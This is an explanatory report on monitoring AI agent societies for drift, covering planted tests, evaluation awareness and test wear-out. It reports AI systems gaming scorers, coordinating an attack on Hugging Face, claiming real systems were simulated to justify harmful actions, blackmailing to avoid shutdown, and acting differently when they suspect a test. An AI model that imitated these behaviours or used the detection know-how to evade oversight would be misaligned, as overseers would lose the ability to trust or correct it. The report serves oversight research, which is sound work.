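
A CUSUM can still miss slow drift if the company keeps recalculating the acceptable rate from recent results. Suppose the failure rate grows by a tenth every month, from 0.5% to 0.55% and so on. It will pass 2% after 15 months, but detecting the first rise by comparing the first two months would take more than 300,000 tests in each month. Helm and colleagues suspect that no monitor can both ignore all legitimate learning and catch every slow saboteur, though they haven't proved it.

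Planted tests partly avoid this problem. Nothing the agents learn about suppliers makes it acceptable to hide an overrun, so the company can keep its 0.5% baseline fixed for that test and change it only when a person has changed the rule. A moving baseline makes more sense for message length or choice of suppliers, where the proper behavior does change. This is an inference from the simulation, in which agents answered factual questions and faced no honeypot scenarios. Its saboteurs were also crude, and its method used data from later steps to calculate each point on the chart, which a live monitor wouldn't have.

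### Keeping a frozen copy for comparison

In March, 98% of the purchasing agents sent back the invoice that lacked an order number, but in June only 80% did. The agents may have become careless, the company may have introduced a new invoice form that hides the missing number, or the model's provider may have released an update.

To tell these apart, the company needs a frozen reference copy, saved in March with the same model version, instructions, memory and settings, which it never allows to learn anything new. In June, it runs the invoice test on the frozen copy and on a copy of the current agents, in the same laboratory setting and with the same tools. If the frozen copy also drops to about 80%, the form or a tool has probably changed. If it still gets 98%, the agents have changed, and the company can swap one part at a time:

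| Model | Memory | Invoices sent back (invented results) |
|---|---|---|
| March | March | 98% |
| June | March | 97% |
| March | June | 81% |
| June | June | 80% |

These results would suggest that the agents' memory caused the drop. The June notes alone reproduce nearly all of it, while the new model alone makes almost no difference. If the drop required the notes and the new model together, the last row would be low and the middle two would stay high.

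Kaplan used a similar control when he put planted questions to two small open models offline. In every session, he ran the unmodified model alongside the versions he had changed. The control was needed because readings of the same unmodified model differed by up to about 3 percentage points between servers. A company that tested its frozen copy on one server in March and its agents on another in June could mistake such a difference for drift.

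Kaplan also ran every version twice to measure how much the results varied when nothing had changed. On questions about whether the model would seek more resources or influence than it needed, the two runs typically differed by about 3 points. With 30 questions in six wordings each, he could reliably detect a drift of about 3 points in the steadiest setup and 6.5 to 11 points in the others. Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness and little from the AI that scored the answers, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better scorer. A tester needs four times as many questions to halve the smallest detectable drift.

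The most important result for overseers is that switching off a model's step-by-step reasoning, a setting they might forget to freeze, can expose hidden drift. Kaplan deliberately made the models drift by training them on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When three quarters of the advice was harmful, one model scored only 1.2 points lower on those questions than after training on correct advice, a difference within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the same model scored 30 points lower. A company that turns off reasoning to save money could therefore see a sudden jump in failures that had been building for months, so it should run its reference copy with reasoning both on and off.

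An overall score can hide drift too. In a preliminary run across seven traits, the combined score moved by a statistically insignificant 2.6 points while the score for self-interest fell by about 18. The company should therefore keep separate results for hiding overruns, splitting orders and failing to report others. Kaplan's models drifted because of deliberate training, so his experiments don't show how fast a society would drift through its shared notes, or whether it would drift in the same way.

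Saving the model may be difficult if the company rents it. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, and can withdraw old versions. Kaplan cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. The model's name hadn't changed, but by the second test its mix of harmful and helpful behavior over long conversations had flipped. If the company can't keep access to the same version, it can still save old replies and compare new ones with them, but it can't repeat an old test on the old model.

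### Watching ordinary work on a limited budget

Planted tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to plant, but an overseer can also inspect ordinary work. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose a way to choose what to inspect in *BRA-Audit*. Their system plants no tests and inspects only what the agents produce during their tasks, whereas Kaplan and Helm and colleagues put their own questions to the models.

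BRA-Audit maps which agents' outputs feed into which others. It prioritizes outputs from agents it hasn't checked recently and outputs that many later steps depend on. Another AI model inspects the selected outputs and the unchecked work that led to them. If it finds a problem, the system stops the affected work from spreading, undoes it and runs it again.

This was tested in benchmark tasks with small groups of agents, a fifth of which had instructions to make the task fail. On coordination puzzles with 4 to 16 agents, the sabotage cut the average score from 0.82 to 0.44, and BRA-Audit brought it back to 0.82. Two more thorough methods scored slightly higher but used more computation. BRA-Audit itself used about twice as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as the same groups did without saboteurs or auditing.

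With a budget of 40%, the system's choice of inspection points gave 86% accuracy on a set of logic problems, compared with 82% when it picked the same number of points at random. More inspection also produced more false alarms. The false alarm rate on clean runs of these problems was zero at a 20% budget, 4.7% at 40% and 12% when the system inspected everything.

A 40% budget would mean inspecting about 80,000 of the purchasing company's 200,000 daily messages. The experiments also tested agents that sabotaged the task from the start, which is easier to notice than a gradual change in standards. The method favors influential agents, so the company could use it to decide where to look for damage but should still plant tests at random to measure drift.

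### What one failure means

Suppose 1% of the agents have drifted. A drifted agent fails 30% of its tests, and a normal agent fails 0.5% of them by mistake. If the company tests all 1,000 agents once, it can expect three failures from the 10 drifted agents and about five from the 990 normal ones. The chance that an agent with one failure has drifted is therefore:

(0.01 × 0.30) ÷ (0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.005) ≈ 38%

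More likely than not, the agent is normal. If it fails a second, independent test, the calculation changes to:

(0.01 × 0.30²) ÷ (0.01 × 0.30² + 0.99 × 0.005²) ≈ 97%

The second figure is correct only if a normal agent that failed once is no more likely than any other normal agent to fail again. This won't be true if both failures have the same innocent cause, such as a message that misled the agent. If the company sends the same message again, and the two results have a correlation of 0.5 for both normal and drifted agents, an agent that fails twice has only a 44% chance of having drifted. If every agent always repeats its first response, the chance stays at 38%, however many times the company sends the message.

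A pass on the second test is also weak evidence. Drifted agents pass 70% of the time, so one independent pass lowers the chance of drift only from 38% to 30%, and getting back to 1% would take 12 passes in a row.

These figures depend on how common drift was to begin with. If 5% of the agents had drifted, the failure rate across the society would be about 2%, the rise that the CUSUM is meant to detect. An agent that failed once would then have a 76% chance of having drifted. A failure is therefore more likely to indicate drift after an alarm, provided the alarm is genuine.

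### Responding to an alarm

Suppose the chart crosses 4.5 after one of the agents that buy computers accepts an offer to hide an overrun. The oversight team should first save the agent's messages, memory, instructions, model version, settings and tool results, before the nightly process condenses the day's notes. It should also keep the replies from earlier tests, including the passes. Kaplan recommends keeping every reply so that a better scorer can grade it later, and a second look may show that agents had been giving increasingly evasive answers that still passed.

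The team then checks whether the agent had permission. For example, a finance manager may have told the computer buyers last week to move small overruns to another cost centre until a system upgrade was finished. If so, the agent followed an instruction and the test was out of date. The team should correct the score, recalculate the chart, and check whether the manager had the authority to give that instruction.

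Meanwhile, the agent still has access to the company's money. Xie lists several possible responses to an alarm, including auditing the agent, having a human review it and suspending a particular feature. With a 38% chance of drift, the team might require human approval for the agent's orders above $500, which would cause little disruption if the agent turns out to be normal. If the agent could transfer large sums or delete records, the team should restrict those permissions before investigating further.

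The repeat test should use a new variant that tests the same rule in a different setting. The first offer came from a colleague in accounts and concerned office equipment, so the next one might come from a supplier that suggests dating a software invoice to next year. The team should also send the variant to some agents that have given no cause for suspicion. If many of them fail it, the variant is probably confusing.

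Next, the team tests the agents that exchange messages with the failed agent or read the same notes, and a similar number that do neither. Suppose 6 of 40 connected agents fail and none of 40 unconnected agents do. If the connection made no difference and the failures were independent, all six would fall in the connected group only 1.3% of the time. That result would suggest that something is spreading through the shared notes, in which case suspending one agent wouldn't stop it.

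The team can use the frozen copy and the saved memory to find the source. If the March model fails with the June notes, the team removes suspicious notes from that copy one at a time until it passes, running the test several times at each step because a single pass could be luck. *DriftGuard* (2026) similarly traces changes in an agent's actions back to its memory. It separates changes in the action, such as a different tool or recipient, from changes in the result. An agent that starts using a new order form has changed its actions but may still charge every order correctly, so the team can give it lower priority than an agent whose orders now end up in the wrong accounts.

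If the source is a note, the team corrects it wherever it has spread and undoes any real orders that relied on it. It then restores the agents' permissions in stages, resets the chart to zero and continues testing with the old 0.5% baseline. If the cause was a legitimate change in the rules, the old baseline no longer applies, so the team has to write a new test and measure the failure rate again before it can use the chart.

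## Whether agents can tell a test from real work

The failure rates, bounds and charts described so far rest on the assumption that an agent treats a planted offer as it would a real one. An agent that recognises the offer as a test may refuse it for that reason alone, and the company would then record a pass that is little evidence of how the agent would respond to a real offer.

*Evaluation awareness* means an agent's ability to recognise a test, or its belief that it is facing one. The term covers noticing a test, saying so, and acting differently because of it, which don't always happen together. A purchasing agent might work out that a colleague in accounts is fictitious because no older message mentions him, write in its reasoning that an offer looks like a test, and refuse the offer when it would otherwise have accepted. But it could also notice the fake and not mention it, or remark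 that the offer looks staged and accept it anyway.

The evidence comes from simulations and offline tests, apart from Anthropic's misconfigured cybersecurity exercises. The purchasing figures are again invented.

### Detecting a test

In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave language models transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation or real use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) repeated this with 500 chat conversations and 37 open models, which anyone can download and inspect. It scored each model by the chance that the model would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

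The best model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, while the people in Needham's study scored 0.819. Of the 37 models, 24 did better than chance. Training mattered more than size. Within a model family, instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) raised the score by 0.05 to 0.17, while making a model ten times larger raised it by only about 0.07. Step-by-step reasoning gave no reliable gain. The largest of these models had 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so a company's own agents may well do better.

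Much of this apparent detection was a response to the prompt's layout. Nayan and colleagues also tested models on 5,733 prompts in which some real requests looked like exam questions and some test questions looked like casual chat. The best score fell to 0.622. Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 0.644 to 0.491, slightly worse than guessing, because it labelled almost anything in an exam format as a test. Such a model might miss a fake offer written as an ordinary message, and it might also mistake a real message in an odd format for a test.

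An agent with tools can look outside the message for clues that it is being tested. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on AISI's research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. A purchasing agent could look up the mock supplier and find that its first order was placed only days earlier.

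### What models say about it

Claude models often mention in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Clubic reports that the four recent models did this in 43–67% of the scenarios in Siren, Anthropic's set of weakened sandboxes, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older models. Sonnet 5.5 had the highest rate, at 67%.

These figures are a lower bound on how often the models suspected a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) gives two reasons. A model may suspect a test without writing it down, and developers often show outsiders only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it. In the paper's simulations, models from several companies could score well by doing something the user hadn't intended. The models very rarely mentioned a test in the text the researchers could read, but they may have suspected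 one more often.

The idea that it might be in a test occurred to Sonnet 5.5 in at least 67% of scenarios. It may have been convinced in fewer, because a model can write that a situation might be a test and dismiss the thought in the next line.

Evaluators had already worried about this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, evaluators at Anthropic, AISI and Apollo Research found that it was much better than earlier models at recognising tests and seemed to behave better as a result. The same worry applies to Siren because the recent models suspected tests more often and misused the honeypot less. Infobae reports that Anthropic can't tell whether suspicion made the models more cautious or training produced both traits.

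A rough calculation suggests that stated suspicion explains only part of the improvement. Mythos 5 misused the honeypot in 25.8% of scenarios and mentioned a test in at least 29%. If it never misused the honeypot when it mentioned a test, its misuse rate in the remaining scenarios was at least 25.8 ÷ 0.71 ≈ 36%. Sonnet 5.5 didn't mention a test in about 33% of scenarios. If it misused the honeypot in 36% of those and never in the others, its overall rate would be about 0.33 × 36% ≈ 12%, but the actual rate was at most 1.6%. For suspicion alone to explain that rate, Sonnet 5.5 would have to suspect a test in about 96% of scenarios and not mention it in nearly a third of those.

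That is possible, but it seems more likely that the models also differ in their willingness to misuse what they find. Training is one possible reason, although Anthropic says it doesn't fully explain the result for Mythos 5.2.

### Whether suspicion improves behavior

In Google DeepMind's AutoHoney tests, models usually schemed less when they suspected a test. But in *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026), O'Rahilly, who helped to build Siren, describes other Anthropic experiments that suggest Claude may respect limits better when it thinks a situation is real.

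Both findings could be right, because an agent that suspects a test may believe that it is being watched, that its actions have no real consequences, or both. An agent with something to hide has a reason to behave well if it thinks it is being watched, while one that only wants to finish its task has less reason to hold back if it thinks its actions have no real consequences. This may explain the difference, since AutoHoney's models had goals that conflicted with their operators' wishes and Siren's models had routine maintenance to do.

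Nayan and colleagues provide some support for separating these beliefs. They gave 35 models 200 harmful requests, each with several framings. The models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Telling them that a grader would assess the response lowered compliance to 13.2%, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. Both statements made the models more careful, even though only the first suggests a test. Calling the situation hypothetical barely changed the average, but raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one model, Qwen2-7B.

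The framing didn't change most models' replies much. Only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing showed a statistically significant effect when a language model scored the replies, and only one did when a keyword search was used instead. In a separate experiment with 2,587 pairs of prompts, a DeepSeek model flatly refused 16.5% of requests when told they were real and 10.7% of the same requests when told they were hypothetical. But it complied with about 11% in both cases, and most of the difference was in ambiguous replies.

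A model that detects tests well doesn't necessarily change its behavior more. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of evaluation awareness across about 35 models, and only one of the 15 pairs of measures was significantly correlated. The models that were best at detecting tests were the least swayed by the framing of harmful requests (a correlation of −0.79). With so few models, the study could easily have missed weaker relationships, but the purchasing company couldn't use a single awareness score to decide how much to discount its results.

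Recognising a test can make the company's agents look either better or worse than they are. An agent that suspects the offer to hide an overrun is a trap will probably refuse it. But an agent that suspects the laboratory benches don't exist might split the order because it thinks no harm can follow.

### Changing the signal inside the model

Researchers can also study what a model has detected without relying on its output. As a model processes text, it computes numbers called *activations*. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to predict from these numbers whether, for example, the text looks like a test.

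Nayan and colleagues asked models whether their developers were currently overseeing them. Rewording the questions cut Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe on its internal activations could still sort the reworded questions almost perfectly, so the information was inside the model even when its answers were wrong. The probe alone can't show whether that information affects what the model does.

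Researchers can *steer* a model by adding a fixed pattern to its activations, which pushes it towards treating the text as a test or as real use. They also try random patterns for comparison, because almost any disturbance might change the model's behavior. When Nayan and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B towards "test", its rate of compliance with 200 harmful requests rose by 7.5 percentage points. Steering it towards "real use" lowered the rate by the same amount, and the random patterns had neither effect.

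That agrees with O'Rahilly's remark, but Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite an opposite result from Anthropic. In some tests of Sonnet 4.5, suppressing the model's stated awareness made misaligned actions in honeypots more likely. These experiments used different models and kinds of misconduct, so an overseer shouldn't assume that either result applies to purchasing agents.

The company could run its own version in a laboratory copy. Suppose no agent fails in 300 ordinary tests, but 12 fail in the same tests with suspicion suppressed. If using a random pattern instead causes no failures, and the agents still handle the matched versions correctly, suspicion was probably hiding a failure rate of about 4%. This method requires access to the model's activations, so a company that rents its model would need the provider's help.

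### Treating real systems as a simulation

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and treat real systems as part of a test, as Claude models did in Anthropic's misconfigured exercises. In July 2026, Anthropic first blamed the models' false belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. By September, the company had changed its mind. Paganini (2026), in *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, describes a longer assessment in which Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

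The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident separately to other copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognised evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. It described the evidence as simulated 72% of the time and otherwise ignored the question.

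Anthropic then replayed the incident from shortly before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, with stronger signs that the systems were real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays with or without the extra evidence. It gave up its original route only when a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

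This makes it hard to accept that Mythos 5 acted as it did because it believed it was in a simulation. Its claims that the environment was simulated may have been partly a justification for continuing. A tool that translates the model's activations into sentences gave some support for this. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated, the tool's output included signs that the model was registering it as real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool's output can be made up.

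Believing the situation was real seems to have mattered more for another model in the incidents, an internal research model. After a long series of checks, it wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. Later it recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack. In replays from that point, it stopped within ten actions 5.5% of the time. The rate fell to zero when Anthropic replaced the company with a fictitious one, and rose to 100% when Anthropic inserted into the model's reasoning a statement that the situation was real.

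Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It was much less likely to proceed when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. So an agent needs to know what it has permission to do as well as whether the situation is real.

These incidents also complicate an argument from Sonnet 4.5's system card, Anthropic's report on the model's testing. As Futurism reported, Anthropic argued that a model is safer doubting an outlandish real situation than playing along with something harmful. That is true if the doubt leads the model to refuse, but in these incidents it gave the models a reason to carry on. Anthropic later tested Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, and they took severely harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. They did so only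 after stating that the environment was simulated. Because it was, the experiment can't show whether they would have stopped in a real one.

A purchasing agent that has seen many fake offers might make a similar mistake and approve a real transfer because it assumes no money can move. The company should tell its agents that the rules also apply during tests, and that they should treat a situation as real whenever they are unsure. It should repeat this where the agent acts, for example on the approval form. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of the limits of its task, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays. It stopped in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

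Agents also need a way to abandon a task. The internal research model had started searching for other systems after its assigned target shut down. In replays where Anthropic let it end a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of discovering the shutdown.

### What recognition does to the bound

Suppose 300 purchasing agents pass a test, and the company has reason to think that 67% of them recognised it. If a recognised test reveals nothing, only 99 results count. The zero-failure formula then gives:

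95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/99) ≈ 3.0%

The bound has risen from 1% to about 3%, but the calculation assumes that agents that have drifted are as likely to recognize a test as those that haven't. An agent that has drifted may be more alert to traps because it has something to hide.

Suppose instead that the company wants to know what proportion of agents have drifted, and that a drifted agent fails every test it doesn't recognise. If drifted agents recognise a share *r* of the tests, the bound on that proportion is about 1% ÷ (1 − *r*).

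| Tests that drifted agents recognise | Largest share of drifted agents consistent with 300 clean tests |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 67% | 3% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 99% |
| 100% | No limit |

The average recognition rate doesn't reveal which row applies. If 2% of the agents have drifted and recognise every test, while the others recognise 66.3%, the average is still 67%. More tests won't help in that case, because the drifted agents will pass all of them.

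Stated suspicion is a poor substitute for *r*. Some agents may suspect a test without saying so, in which case fewer than 99 of the tests may be informative. Some agents that mentioned a test may also have behaved exactly as they would have in real work, and their results would still count. The company could report bounds of 1% and 3% to show how much depends on whether those results are included, but neither bound covers a drifted agent that suspects a test and doesn't say so.

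Discarding every test in which an agent mentions suspicion can also distort the sample. Strong temptations probably look more artificial than mild ones, so the remaining 99 tests may consist mostly of mild offers. The company should compare the mix of offers before and after the exclusion. It should also keep any failures despite suspicion, because an agent that hides an overrun when it thinks somebody is watching is at least as worrying as one that hides it without suspecting anything.

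### When most temptations are fake

An agent doesn't need to spot anything odd in a message to suspect a test. It may simply know that most such offers are fake. Take a team of 20 purchasing agents, each of which receives a real offer to hide an overrun about once a month. That comes to roughly five real offers a week. If the company plants another 100 to get results quickly, the chance that any given offer is a test is:

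100 ÷ (100 + 5) ≈ 95%

An agent that knows this has a strong incentive to refuse. If it weighs gains against losses, accepting is worthwhile only when the gain from a real offer is more than 20 times the loss from failing a test.

This may prevent misconduct, but it limits what the company can learn. If the agents can't distinguish planted offers from real ones, their test results are a fair guide to how they handle real offers while the programme is running. The results don't show how the agents would behave if the company stopped testing, or if an offer contained a clue that it was real.

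The deterrent also weakens as agents get better at recognising tests. Suppose they recognise 90% of the planted offers but mistake 10% of the real ones for tests. Each week, 10 planted offers and 4.5 real ones will look genuine, so such an offer has a 69% chance of being a test. If the agents recognise 99% of the planted offers, the chance drops to 18%. The company would still be running 100 tests a week, but an agent could accept offers that look genuine with much less risk of getting caught.

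The company can avoid much of this problem by testing less often. Ten tests a day across all 1,000 agents would add 70 planted offers a week to about 230 real ones, so any given offer would have about a 23% chance of being a test. That would give a dishonest agent some reason to be careful without letting the others dismiss every odd offer as a test, but the company would get its answers more slowly.

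It is uncertain whether language models respond to these odds. The effect of the grader warning suggests they might, but the claim that the situation was real had a slightly larger effect, so the warning may only have made the request seem more serious. Mythos 5 did respond to the presence of an audience. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic described them as private, compared with 13% otherwise. This was only a change in what it said, and Anthropic doesn't consider the effect large. A proper test of deterrence would involve giving different groups of agents different odds of a test and comparing what they do.

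### Checking whether the tests look real

Before using a set of tests, the company can have a separate model try to tell them from real work. The overseers mix planted offers with real ones, remove the labels, and have the model estimate the chance that each is a test. They can score the model as Nayan and colleagues did, where a score of 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

The company needs to compare its fake offers to bend the rules with real ones. If it compares them with ordinary messages about chairs, the model can tell the two apart just by looking for misconduct. At a rate of one real offer in about 6,000 messages, collecting 200 would mean searching 1.2 million messages, or six days of the company's traffic.

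AISI used a more informative version of this check in its tests for research sabotage. It replayed real tasks through its testing system, and models couldn't reliably distinguish the replays from the original records. This suggests that the system itself wasn't a source of clues. But the models could recognise the safety scenarios to some extent, so the clues were probably in the scenarios. The purchasing company could similarly replay some real offers through its testing system. If the model can identify the replays, the company should look for technical clues such as odd timestamps. If it can identify only the planted offers, the company should write those more convincingly.

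The sorting model should have the same tools and background information as the agents, because a message that looks ordinary on its own may contradict the staff directory. Even then, its score measures what a model can detect when asked to look, and the agents may notice less in the middle of their work. In Anthropic's incident, separate copies of Mythos 5 recognised far more evidence that the situation was real than the model had acknowledged during the incident.

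A good average score can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose 10% of real offers mention something that never appears in a test, such as last month's phone call with a supplier, and the other 90% are indistinguishable from tests. The score would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. With 200 offers of each kind, chance can move the score by about 0.06 in either direction, so the company could mistake this result for guessing. But an agent that accepted only offers containing such a clue could pass every test while accepting one real offer in ten.

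AISI found no sabotage by the three Claude models it tested, but it similarly acknowledges that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. The purchasing company should therefore examine the real offers that the sorting model most confidently identifies as real, find out which details revealed this, and include those details in some of its tests.

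## How tests wear out when agents share knowledge or are retrained

A planted offer that fools every purchasing agent in March may fool none of them by April. The agents may have warned one another about it, or the developer may have trained the next model on that offer or others like it. Either way, the company could mistake the lower failure rate for better behavior. The evidence on sharing comes mainly from a real incident during a developer's evaluations, and the evidence on training from offline tests. The purchasing figures are again invented.

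### What OpenAI's agents told one another

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is probably the best-documented case of agents pooling what they knew about a test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI examining it for METR and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. But the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks can't be solved in the intended way, and agents stuck on such tasks started looking for ways to cheat. One of them found it could leave messages in a software store that all the agents used.

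Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted there. Within five days, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

Many of the messages were about the scorer, the program that would decide whether each agent had passed. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. About 60% mainly wanted to understand the scorer or get its code, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely, but they also judge overall that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

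The incident shows how knowledge of a test can spread after one agent learns something useful about it. The agent that started the message board later passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer then coordinated hundreds of others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that information about the scorer would reach the rest after they themselves had shut down. These agents knew they were working on a benchmark, though, so the incident can't show whether purchasing agents would recognise a hidden test.

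Deleting the messages solved the problem only briefly. Earlier agents had also built a message board, which OpenAI erased on 6 July when it replaced the shared store. By 8 July, agents in the next experiment were leaving messages for one another again.

False beliefs also spread. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers. But they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's scorer never read the transcripts. Purchasing agents could convince one another that every message from accounts is a test, and start ignoring real ones.

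An overseer also can't count on agents to report that a test has leaked. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human to the hacking or cheating, but none that did. However, most of the agents OpenAI launched never joined the board. One researcher noted that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain why they shared so readily. Purchasing agents that have learned to work as a team might share just as readily.

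Agents can also pick up information that nobody meant to send them. AISI's sandboxed agent reconstructed some of its evaluators' research history from its surroundings. In AISI's cybersecurity exercise, later agents used instructions that an earlier one had left behind. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents shrugged off stop warnings and grabbed restricted data*, the security lab Irregular found in November 2026 that agents given a record of earlier stopped runs learned from it.

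### How quickly 1,000 agents learn of a test

Nobody seems to have measured how fast news of a planted test spreads through a working agent society, but a simple mathematical model suggests how fast it might. Suppose one of the 1,000 purchasing agents works out that the budget offer is a test. Every day, each agent that knows tells two others chosen at random, some of which will already have heard.

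If *K* agents know today, an agent that doesn't know has a (1 − 2/999)^K chance of hearing from none of them. So tomorrow's number is about:

K + (1,000 − K) × [1 − (1 − 2/999)^K]

| Day | Agents that know about the test |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 77 |
| 6 | 480 |
| 7 | 800 |
| 8 | 960 |
| 10 | 999 |

The chance that a randomly chosen agent knows about the test rises from 8% on day 4 to 80% on day 7. A company that checked for leaks on day 4 might decide it had nothing to worry about.

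How fast a test wears out also depends on how many agents recognise it at first and how they share what they know. If the company sends the same offer to 50 of its 1,000 agents on the first day and all 50 recognise it as a test, about 680 agents know by day 3. If only one agent recognises it and agents share ten times more slowly, it takes roughly five weeks for half of them to find out. But if that agent puts a warning in a note that all the agents read every morning, the test is spoiled by the next day.

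The model assumes that the news is never lost or distorted in retelling, but it often will be. An agent that has heard about a fake offer may also fail to recognise it when it arrives. The table therefore shows how fast agents could hear about a test, and the number able to avoid it would grow more slowly.

### Reusing, rotating and holding back scenarios

The safest plan is to use each scenario once, which also gives the company the most independent results. But writing 300 scenarios at half an hour each would take 150 hours, and the company would be tempted to save time with a template. Agents could then learn to recognise the template, even if the names and amounts are always new.

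If the company wants to send one scenario to many agents, it should send it to all of them within an hour or so and then retire it. If it spread the same tests over two weeks, most of the later ones would reach agents that might already know about them.

Rotating scenarios is of limited help when agents remember them. Suppose the company has 30 scenarios, uses one a day and starts again the next month. If the agents keep what they learn, nearly all of them could know about most of the scenarios by the time the second round begins. Setting a scenario aside works only if the agents' notes about it expire or the company replaces the agents and their memory before using it again.

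Canary scenarios are harder to protect because they depend on repetition. Agents can safely learn to send back an invoice without an order number, since that is the rule, but they should not learn that the invoice arriving every Monday from the same unfamiliar supplier is a test. The company should keep the rule constant and vary the supplier, the amount and the day.

A worn-out test can hide real drift. Suppose the true failure rate has risen from 0.5% to 2%, but half the agents know about the test and always pass it. The company then records a failure rate of 1%. On the running chart described earlier, the alarm would take about five months on average to go off, instead of one.

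The company can find out whether its tests are wearing out by holding some of them back. When it first writes 100 scenarios, it should pick 20 at random and store them where neither the agents nor the people who write their instructions can see them. Without random selection, the reserve might contain the hardest scenarios or the ones nobody liked.

Six months later, the company runs 300 tests with the old scenarios and 300 with the reserve. If the old scenarios produce no failures and the reserve produces nine, the old ones have probably worn out. If both sets were equally likely to produce a failure and the results were independent, all nine would come from the reserve only about 0.2% of the time.

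The company can check this by running the old scenarios on its frozen copy of the March agents, whose memory contains no warnings about them. If that copy still fails them as often as it did in March, the offers are still as tempting as they were then, and something about the current agents has changed. The company should use its held-back scenarios sparingly, because each one starts to wear out the first time an agent sees it.

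### When developers train on the tests

A test can also lose its value even if no agent tells another about it. When a model fails the test, its developer will want to fix the problem, and that test is an obvious source of training examples.

Siren, Anthropic's set of weakened sandboxes, shows why the results can then be hard to interpret. Clubic reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 made less use of the material outside its sandbox as its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) progressed. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic had added training against rule-breaking to its supervised examples and some of its reinforcement learning. O'Rahilly, one of the researchers behind Siren, said this could be a main reason for the improvement.

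Training could have caused the fall by making the model less willing to cross a boundary to finish a job, or by teaching it to be careful in situations that look like Siren while leaving it as willing as before to cross boundaries elsewhere. It may well have done some of both.

Anthropic has evidence from other experiments that the second kind of learning is a real risk. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop models from taking drastic actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers generated tens of thousands of scenarios that resembled the tests, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the model had refused to take such actions. This only lowered the failure rate from 22% to 15%. When they used responses that also explained the ethical reasons for refusing, the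 rate fell to about 3%, and more training data lowered it to about 1%.

Training on scenarios that resembled the tests didn't reduce misbehavior in broader audits that the researchers had kept out of training. A company that saw only the test results would wrongly think it had nearly solved the problem. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

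Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received some of this training, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from the training scenarios. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training on the tests. Evaluators also found Sonnet 4.5 unusually good at recognising tests, and it misbehaved more in some of them when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) interprets this kind of result as a sign that near-zero failure rates were due to awareness rather than better conduct.

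Training can also improve test results without using data that resembles the tests. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. These looked very different from the tests, in which the model itself has to act. The model improved on the tests as much as it did when trained on 28 times as much lookalike data, and it did better on a broader assessment. In another experiment, training on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

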